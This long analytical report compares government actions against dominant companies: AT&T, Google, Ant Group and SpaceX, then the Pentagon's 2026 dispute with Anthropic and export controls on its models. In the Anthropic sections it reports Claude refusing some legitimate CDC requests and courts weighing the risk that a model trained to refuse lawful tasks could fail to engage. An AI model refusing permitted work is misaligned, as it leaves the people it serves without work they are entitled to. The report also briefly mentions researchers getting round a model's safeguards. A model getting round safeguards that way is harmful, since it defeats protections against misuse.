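AT&T proposed terms in 1954, and the settlement of January 1956 largely followed them. The company avoided a breakup, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents to almost anyone without charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. A House subcommittee investigated the settlement and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit".

The Justice Department filed its third major case against AT&T in November 1974, accusing the company of refusing to connect rival long-distance companies and rival equipment to its local networks. The Defense Department objected again, arguing in a study that a breakup would harm national security. AT&T wanted to use the study in court as an admission by the government, and Judge Harold Greene considered whether it could in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* (1981). According to the text on vLex, a legal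 database, the technical parts of the study drew on data from AT&T, although the Defense Department had apparently opposed a breakup since at least 1956.

This time the official in charge resisted pressure to settle from the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration. William Baxter, a Stanford law professor who had become head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in 1981, promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". Both of his superiors had withdrawn from the case because of conflicts of interest, as History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* explains, so he answered directly to the White House. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the separation took effect on 1 January 1984, just over nine years after the lawsuit began.

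The armed forces were about as dependent on AT&T in 1981 as they had been in 1956, so dependence alone cannot explain the different results. The attorney general of the 1950s accepted the Defense Department's argument, but Baxter did not. The government met the military's concern another way, by creating a committee in 1982 through which the telephone companies could plan for emergencies together.

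### What free patents and a breakup did for innovation

The 1956 settlement left AT&T's structure alone and changed only who could use its patents, so it is an unusually clean test of forced licensing. Watzinger and colleagues measured later inventions by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They matched each Bell patent with patents that other companies had obtained in the same year and technical field and that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. The comparison covered 4,533 Bell patents and about 70,000 others.

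Citations to the Bell patents and the comparison patents rose together until 1954. Over about the next five years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than the comparison predicted, or about 1,000 extra citations. Small and young companies accounted for most of the increase. Start-ups and individual inventors cited Bell's patents 32% more, while large, established companies cited them only about 6% more. The increase began a year before the settlement. Watzinger and colleagues attribute this early start to AT&T's 1954 offer, after which companies could see that free licences were likely.

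There was no such increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report the same contrast in the published version. Manufacturers could now copy Bell's telephone technology for free, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. In electronics and other fields where Bell did not control the customers, newcomers could use its patents to build and sell products. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmaker Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping the American semiconductor industry get started.

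Patent citations are a rough measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them. But the contrast between industries is more reliable than the exact percentage, and it bears on proposals to make a leading AI company share its technology. Access to a model's weights would help a rival that has computing power and customers much more than one whose potential customers all had to buy through the leader.

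The breakup dealt with the problem that free patents had left unsolved. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, report that the share of equipment the local companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. They compared patenting in the technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. American inventors filed about 19% more telecommunications patents a year than the comparison predicted, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%. Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter, but it produced no fewer important inventions.

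Many people had feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories, so this is encouraging evidence for anyone considering a similar remedy. But it comes from one company in a decade when telephone technology was changing quickly anyway. Watzinger and Schnitzer tried to rule out changes in patent law and regulation as the cause, and found a similar rise in oil patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. They had few other cases to test, because AT&T was the only monopolist the United States had broken up under this part of antitrust law in a century.

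### Google and the arrival of chatbots

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google on 20 October 2020. Google had paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through the exclusive agreements behind these payments. The agreements kept rivals from gathering the searches they needed to improve their results.

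The case began under President Trump and continued under President Biden, and Trump's second administration then demanded that Google sell its Chrome browser. Despite unusually steady support from both parties, the case took almost five years to get from the lawsuit to a decision on remedies.

Mehta issued that decision in *United States v. Google LLC* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 2 September 2025. He banned exclusive agreements and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results while they built their own systems. Google could keep Chrome and continue paying to be the default search engine if the deals were not exclusive. The order runs for six years.

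AI changed the case between the verdict and the remedy. No witness at the first trial described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing talked about little else. Mehta wrote that AI might prove a "game changer" and that judges were not good at predicting the future. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) concluded that competition from AI had spared Google the worst outcomes.

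Mehta said he left Chrome alone because Google had not used it to impose the illegal restraints. He thought a ban on payments would badly hurt some of the companies that received them. AI also made the order broader. Mehta did not want Google to use its position in search to take over the market for chatbots, so the ban on exclusive deals covers its Gemini app, and AI companies can qualify for its search data. A further opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in December 2025, mentioned OpenAI as a competitor that would have no trouble renewing its qualification each year, so a remedy against one leading AI company may strengthen another.

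Lawyers disagree about whether the remedies are strong enough. Sharma (2025) argues in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough* that the remedies will not open the market while Google can still pay for default placement. Melamed (2025) thinks, in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, that Mehta was right to refuse a breakup and mostly fitted the remedy to the offence.

There has been little chance to find out who is right. The order took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to share any data because a technical committee was still working out the terms, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google is appealing against the whole ruling and wants AI companies barred from receiving the data. The Justice Department and the states have also appealed, seeking the ban on payments for default status. Without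 it, the states say, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Both sides asked the court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the case began.

### Power that antitrust law does not cover

The Sherman Act of 1890, the law behind the cases against AT&T and Google, forbids a company to monopolise a market through anticompetitive conduct but allows a monopoly won with a better product. Google's appeal depends on this distinction. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," its lawyers wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department responds that Google's exclusive contracts were not competition on the merits.

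An AI company could become the most powerful company in the country without breaking any antitrust rule. Suppose it develops a model far better than anyone else's and uses it only for its own research, and its executives become so influential that ministers consult them before making decisions. The company has not overcharged a customer or shut out a competitor, and since it sells nothing, it has no market share for a court to measure. Its lobbying is also legal, and American courts generally protect attempts to influence the government from antitrust claims, even when companies lobby together to hurt a rival.

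Antitrust courts would also be unlikely to make this company sell its model, so Ajeya Cotra's proposed rule requiring it to do so would probably need a new act of Congress. Companies can usually choose whom they deal with, and the Supreme Court has warned judges against imposing a duty to deal that they cannot properly supervise. Mehta ordered Google to share data only after finding that it had broken the law, and he limited the order to data connected with the offence.

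Antitrust law once had a broader focus. Senator John Sherman, for whom the 1890 act is named, compared monopolists to kings. In 1979 the law professor Robert Pitofsky argued in *The Political Content of Antitrust* that judges should consider the political dangers of concentrated wealth as well as prices, but American courts were by then moving towards an almost exclusive concern with economic effects. Pitofsky's approach would cover more of the power that worries Cotra, but judges would have to decide how much political influence is too much, with no obvious way to measure it.

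Merger law is more useful here because it lets a government act before any harm occurs. It could stop a leading AI company from buying its closest rival or an important chip supplier, but not from getting further ahead through its own research.

### Ant Group's cancelled share sale

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the Chinese payment service Alipay. By 2020 it was also arranging loans for hundreds of millions of people. It planned to sell at least $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong that November, which would have been the largest share sale up to then. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that excessive regulation was holding back innovation. On 2 November four financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's senior executives. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next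 day, two days before trading was due to start.

Apart from the speech, regulators had a serious worry about Ant's lending. Ant had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of outstanding loans, roughly $300 billion, but had put up only about 2% of the money itself. Banks supplied most of the rest and took most of the losses when borrowers failed to pay, while Ant collected fees. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators proposed requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If that rule had applied to every loan Ant arranged, Ant's own share would have risen from about 40 billion yuan to more than 600 billion. It would have needed as much capital as a large bank, when investors had been about to buy its shares as a technology company.

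China's market regulator began investigating Alibaba in December 2020. The following April it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. Regulators told Ant to reorganise as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the voting rights fell from more than half to about 6%. Ant paid a fine of about 7.1 billion yuan that July, and officials signalled that the campaign was over. In February 2025 Xi Jinping, China's leader, invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders. By then the government wanted private companies to revive growth and compete in AI.

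China fined Alibaba less than four months after announcing its investigation, while the United States took more than five years to put its remedies against Google into effect. China's unified leadership is an obvious explanation. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2020 that Xi had personally decided to stop Ant Group's share sale. No opposition party or independent court could delay him, and Alibaba publicly accepted its fine instead of appealing.

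But China's leadership was less united than this suggests. The securities regulator had approved Ant's Shanghai listing on 21 October 2020, less than two weeks before it and other agencies summoned Ma. Officials had also let Ant grow for years with light supervision. Its money-market fund, launched in 2013, had become the largest in the world by 2017. Angela Zhang, a scholar of Chinese law, argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulators typically hold back while the top leaders seem to favour an industry, then overreact when the signal changes. If Zhang is right, centralised power explains both the sudden action in 2020 and some of the delay before it.

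Political rivalry may even have given Xi an extra reason to act against Ant. In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials examining Ant's investors had found people with ties to political families who might challenge him. Randall Schweller's theory treats divisions among leaders as an obstacle to action, but Xi had already gained the upper hand and may have wanted to stop Ant from enriching his rivals.

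The costs appear large but are hard to measure. In July 2023 Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of its value in the planned sale. Part of that fall reflects the policy's aim of making Ant hold more capital, which makes a lender less profitable. Alibaba's shares lost more than two-thirds of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, but that period also included Covid lockdowns, a property slump, and Chinese campaigns against private tutoring and the taxi app Didi. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose by about 6% on the first trading day after its fine, because the penalty ended months of uncertainty. Investors seem to have feared further government action more than the fine itself.

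### The threat to SpaceX

The US government found SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, too useful to punish. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk over a budget bill, President Trump suggested saving money by cancelling the federal contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would ground Dragon, the only American spacecraft then carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours.

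The White House told the Defense Department and NASA to examine about $22 billion of SpaceX contracts in case Trump chose to retaliate, according to Reuters. On 9 June the agency that manages federal purchasing asked departments for a "scorecard" on each contract, giving its value and any competitor that could do the work. Officials concluded that most of the contracts were too important to cancel, according to Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). Unnamed officials gave this account to the Wall Street Journal.

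Structural power usually leaves little evidence, but in this case officials seem to have listed what the government could not replace. The review had reached its conclusion by mid-July, before Trump and Musk reconciled and while Musk was still promising to start a rival political party. The reconciliation may explain why nobody revived the threat.

The government has since become more dependent on SpaceX. The company won at least $10 billion in new contracts between Musk's departure from government in May 2025 and November 2026, according to a left-leaning nonprofit's figures in Novelly (2026), *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress*. Novelly puts SpaceX's share of American orbital launches in 2025 at nearly 94%, while Politico puts its share of launches at 85%. In October 2026 the Space Force gave SpaceX six more national security launches because a competing rocket, Vulcan, was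 grounded (SatNews, 2026, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*). Vulcan returned to flight in November and failed again.

Meanwhile, SpaceX needs the government less. It earned about $2.1 billion from launches in the first nine months of 2026, against $12.8 billion from its Starlink internet service and $10.9 billion from AI, according to Brumfiel, in *SpaceX's giant rocket may leave NASA in the dust*. It plans to replace the Falcon 9 rocket, which carries most military satellites, with the much larger Starship. Many of those satellites do not fit Starship. When the Space Force recently tried to book three missions, SpaceX declined and no other company offered to fly them, according to a Politico report relayed by Boggioni (2026), in *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program*. Dreier (2026), in *Starship's triumph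 and Vulcan's failure*, points out that NASA deliberately helped create a launch industry in which it would be one customer among many. The policy worked so well that NASA is no longer a large enough customer to influence SpaceX's plans.

The Pentagon has begun to support SpaceX's competitors. In autumn 2026 it agreed to lend Rocket Lab and Stoke Space $150 million each so that it could rely less on one supplier. This balancing comes late, since Rocket Lab's new rocket will not fly before 2027, and Jalopnik's *SpaceX's Rivals Are Already Filling The Void Left By Falcon 9* gives 2029 as the date for Stoke's.

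Politicians also judge SpaceX largely by its owner. In June 2025, Trump threatened the company's government contracts, but shortly before the November 2026 election he promised to protect Musk. After winning control of Congress in that election, Democrats promised to investigate Musk's businesses, including how the military came to depend on SpaceX.

### Speed and dependence

The cases differ in what each government wanted as well as in how long it took.

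| Case | Main aim | First action to remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1913 | Stop the purchase of rivals | 5 months | AT&T gave up Western Union but kept its local monopolies |
| AT&T, 1949 | Open the equipment market | 7 years | Free patent licences, no breakup |
| AT&T, 1974 | Open the equipment and long-distance markets | 9 years | Breakup |
| Google, 2020 | Open the search market | 5 years and 3 months | Ban on exclusive deals and some data sharing, with appeals pending |
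| Ant, 2020 | Reduce financial risk and tighten control | 1 day to stop the share sale, 2 years and 8 months to the final fine | Reorganisation, fines and the founder's loss of control |
| SpaceX, 2025 | Punish its owner and cut spending | None | Contracts continued and grew |

The case against Google was slow because the government had to prove it in court and then defend the result on appeal. Dependence on the company does not explain the delay. Federal agencies use Google's products, but none of them needed Google to be the default search engine on people's phones. In China, regulators could stop Ant's share sale with a single decision and leave Alipay running, so the public kept the service it relied on.

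Dependence has more to do with whether a government acts and how far it goes. The Defense Department's need for Bell Laboratories helped keep AT&T whole in 1956, and the government's need for rockets protected SpaceX in 2025. Baxter's success in the 1980s shows that a determined official can overcome resistance like the Defense Department's. But that breakup left AT&T's telephone lines, factories and engineers in operation under different owners, while cancelling SpaceX's contracts would have left the government without launches, because no replacement rocket was available that summer.

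## Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, and what did the courts decide?

Although officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts in 2025 found that they could not do without the company, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought he could replace Anthropic. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the meeting and gives the fullest account of the dispute.

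American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would choose a target and launch the strike itself.

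In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, exchanged draft contract language from December to March. Meanwhile, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

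An Anthropic executive added to the distrust by asking one of the department's software suppliers about Claude's role in an overseas military operation. Press reports that Anthropic filed in court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, but Michael later cited the executive's question as a sign of risk.

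At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, if it refused. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

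Michael wrote a four-page risk memo the next working day, Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The D.C. Circuit was therefore not hearing an appeal from Lin's decisions.

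| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Feared conduct | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding an unwanted function or otherwise subverting it | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
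| Products covered | Technology for national security systems | Information technology bought by federal agencies |
| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Main procedural check | Consultation with officials, and an explanation to Congress of the milder measures considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to reply first, unless the need is urgent |
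| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |

If a supplier openly built software that would not fire a missile without human approval, officials using the first law would have to show a risk that the supplier was an adversary who might subvert the system. Under the second law, they might only have to show that building in the refusal counts as manipulating the product. The two courts disagreed about little else in the statutes.

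### Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and both February announcements, and on 27 August she ruled against the government. She found that section 3252 concerns covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes, but the department tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

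Hegseth also skipped required steps. He stated that no milder measure would work, but Lin found no evidence that he had considered one, and he did not discuss any in his letters to Congress. Defence regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government admitted that no law authorised the order for contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

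On free speech, the government had to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin concluded that it had not shown this. The department had accepted the restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and its records first mention such a risk after the argument became public. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. Lin therefore found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She also found that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

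I think retaliation explains the breadth of the punishment better than it explains the decision to stop using Claude. Hegseth tied his ultimatum to the contract clause and delivered it two days before Amodei publicly refused, although the press had been covering the dispute for weeks. Banning contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic did not make military software more reliable. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

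### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

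On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" broadly, to include arranging or controlling how a product works. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

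The majority had some evidence that Claude might refuse official work. In 2025 its commercial version rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas reasoned that a company that could train its model to refuse tasks could also train a later version to enforce its contract. A defence system that used Claude might then "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

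The court also accepted Hegseth's finding that milder measures would not be enough. The National Law Review's summary, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, explains that the judges let him make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. They held that the department had needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. They rejected the free-speech claim because the department had worked with Anthropic while the company campaigned publicly on AI safety for years, and had excluded it only when it refused the contract clause.

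Lin had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same years of cooperation, which she thought showed that the restrictions had not worried the department until the company criticised it. The courts were also judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from Defense Department work, while Lin was also considering the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

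Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 should cover only subversive or deceptive acts similar to those listed before it, which include sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that the government disliked. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Such a company might also qualify as a supply-chain risk, because it could deny the government access.

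Katsas has a good textual argument, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have copied "adversary" from the older law. But an American company can also commit sabotage, so the change does not settle what "manipulate" means. The majority's definition would cover every leading AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The main limit on the law would then be the requirement that exclusion be necessary, and the court gave Hegseth wide latitude on that question.

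On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the judges would probably agree to a rehearing, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

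For now, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Defense Department, but other agencies may use it. Lin's injunction against the section 3252 designation is permanent.

### Who decides what a military AI may do

The government's best argument is that a commander needs to know in advance that a system will work, and no set of tests can cover every situation in a war. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every leading model, but Anthropic had named lawful tasks that it did not want its model to perform, which gave the department a particular reason to worry about refusals. A commander facing a missile attack might also not have time to ask for an exception. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's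 leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get one.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, accepts that judges may review national security claims. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

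Anthropic's best argument is that it was describing the limits of its own product. A model that misidentifies targets is dangerous to soldiers and civilians, and the company knew more than the department about how Claude fails. Anthropic could not technically enforce its contract terms on installed models or see what the department asked Claude to do. A promise to obey the law also offers less protection where the law is out of date, as Anthropic thought it was for surveillance. The department could buy from another company if it disagreed.

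At the February meeting Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to Lin, but he would not let a supplier hold a veto. The dispute was therefore largely about who had the right to decide. Katsas sided with the government on this in his closing paragraph, which leaves the balance between overly cautious and overly permissive AI to the president and the defence secretary.

The planning argument seems to me a good reason to keep Claude out of weapons and command systems during the disagreement, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to draft a report. The National Law Review notes that it is unclear how far the ban applies to ordinary office tools, and that some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

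### Agencies that went on using Anthropic's models

The government still wanted to use Claude. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, although Treasury, the State Department and others cut the company off within days of Trump's order. The Associated Press' *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026) reported that after Lin's March injunction, the administration removed the security-risk label covered by her order and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to continue using Claude.

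On 7 April, Anthropic announced a programme to use Mythos, its most capable model, to find and fix security flaws. It briefed senior officials and later gave government partners access. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Around the same time, according to press reports in the California court file, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier.

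Lin thought these dealings were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. That may go slightly too far, since an agency might distrust a supplier and still use its product under close supervision, especially if nobody else sells anything as good. But supervised use is less intrusive than exclusion, and Hegseth had certified that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

### What the government was trying to achieve

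In this dispute, the government objected to conditions on the use of Claude and asked for wider access to it. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have given officials more of Anthropic's technology without reducing what the company could build. Neither supply-chain law lets officials limit the size of the models a company trains, the computing power it buys or its lead over rivals.

The designations do not count as balancing under the test proposed earlier. They applied only to Anthropic, although OpenAI's and Google's models were about as capable, and on 4 March the department was still offering Anthropic a contract that would have left it just as powerful.

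Hegseth's order to contractors is a partial exception, because it could have limited Anthropic's capability even though he issued it over contract terms. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and both do business with the military. If they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic could have struggled to train or run its models. Lin's injunction blocked the order after four weeks.

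Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, which is close to what Ben Thompson predicted a state would refuse to tolerate. But after Mythos demonstrated Anthropic's capabilities, much of the government moved closer to the company. Charles Lindblom's account of structural power, in which officials treat a business leniently because they need it, explains this shift better than Thompson's prediction does. It is only a partial explanation, because Lin's injunction had already allowed civilian agencies to resume working with Anthropic, and the Pentagon kept defending its remaining designation until it won.

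Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Yet investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion by the September ruling, up from $380 billion in February. The D.C. Circuit cited the higher figure as a reason to doubt that the designation had badly damaged Anthropic's reputation.

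Anthropic's growth is weak evidence about what the original orders would have done, because the injunction suspended the harshest of them so early. It is better evidence about the section 4713 designation, which remained in force and did not stop the company's value from more than doubling. Military contracts were a small part of Anthropic's business, so losing them gave Amodei little financial reason to give in, and Hegseth did not get the unrestricted access he had demanded. He may have had more effect on other suppliers. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and after the September ruling a company that wants to put conditions on military use has more reason to keep quiet about them.

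## How did the US government come to restrict AI model releases in June 2026?

While Anthropic fought the Pentagon's designation in court, other officials worried about what its newest models would let anyone do. In April the company had kept Mythos from the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed before safeguards. The same month Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying a security review of models before release. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reported that he compared the review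 to the approval of new drugs.

### An order postponed, then signed

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, with technology executives beside him. The draft invited companies to share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Participation was voluntary and the text disclaimed any licensing system, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, so the draft was much milder than Hassett's comparison had implied.

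Between the evening before the ceremony and the next morning, Trump spoke with Elon Musk, who runs xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and David Sacks, an investor who advised him on AI. He then called off the signing hours before it was due to take place. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes one person familiar with the discussions who gave a simpler reason, that the president "just hates regulation". OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*.

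The postponement is better evidence of how much a few well-placed people could do in one night than of structural power. In Charles Lindblom's account of structural power, officials drop a rule because they fear the economic damage. Trump's public explanation resembles that account, but a president who already dislikes regulation does not need that fear to drop a rule.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners,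 and to work with officials to select those partners.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. This gave agencies no new power to require a licence, but it did not ban licensing. Another clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department thought one of its own already allowed it to require licences.

### How one letter took two models off the market

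Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos, which has fewer, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Within days Amazon's researchers found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An official said the administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

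Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

Export controls usually work through published lists. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes a kind of product and the destinations for which exporters need a licence, and any company can check whether the rule covers its goods. BIS can also privately notify a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now requires a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public draft or comment period, and BIS had previously used such letters to stop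 sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Few people have to approve such a letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through such a review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The letter also cut off American users, though it did not mention them. Under the deemed export principle, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as sending it to that person's home country, so Anthropic had to cut off its own foreign employees. Unlike a chip exporter, which knows who its buyers are, Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and could not reliably tell in real time which of them were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington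 made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to reach a domestic product.

### Was access to a model an export?

The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

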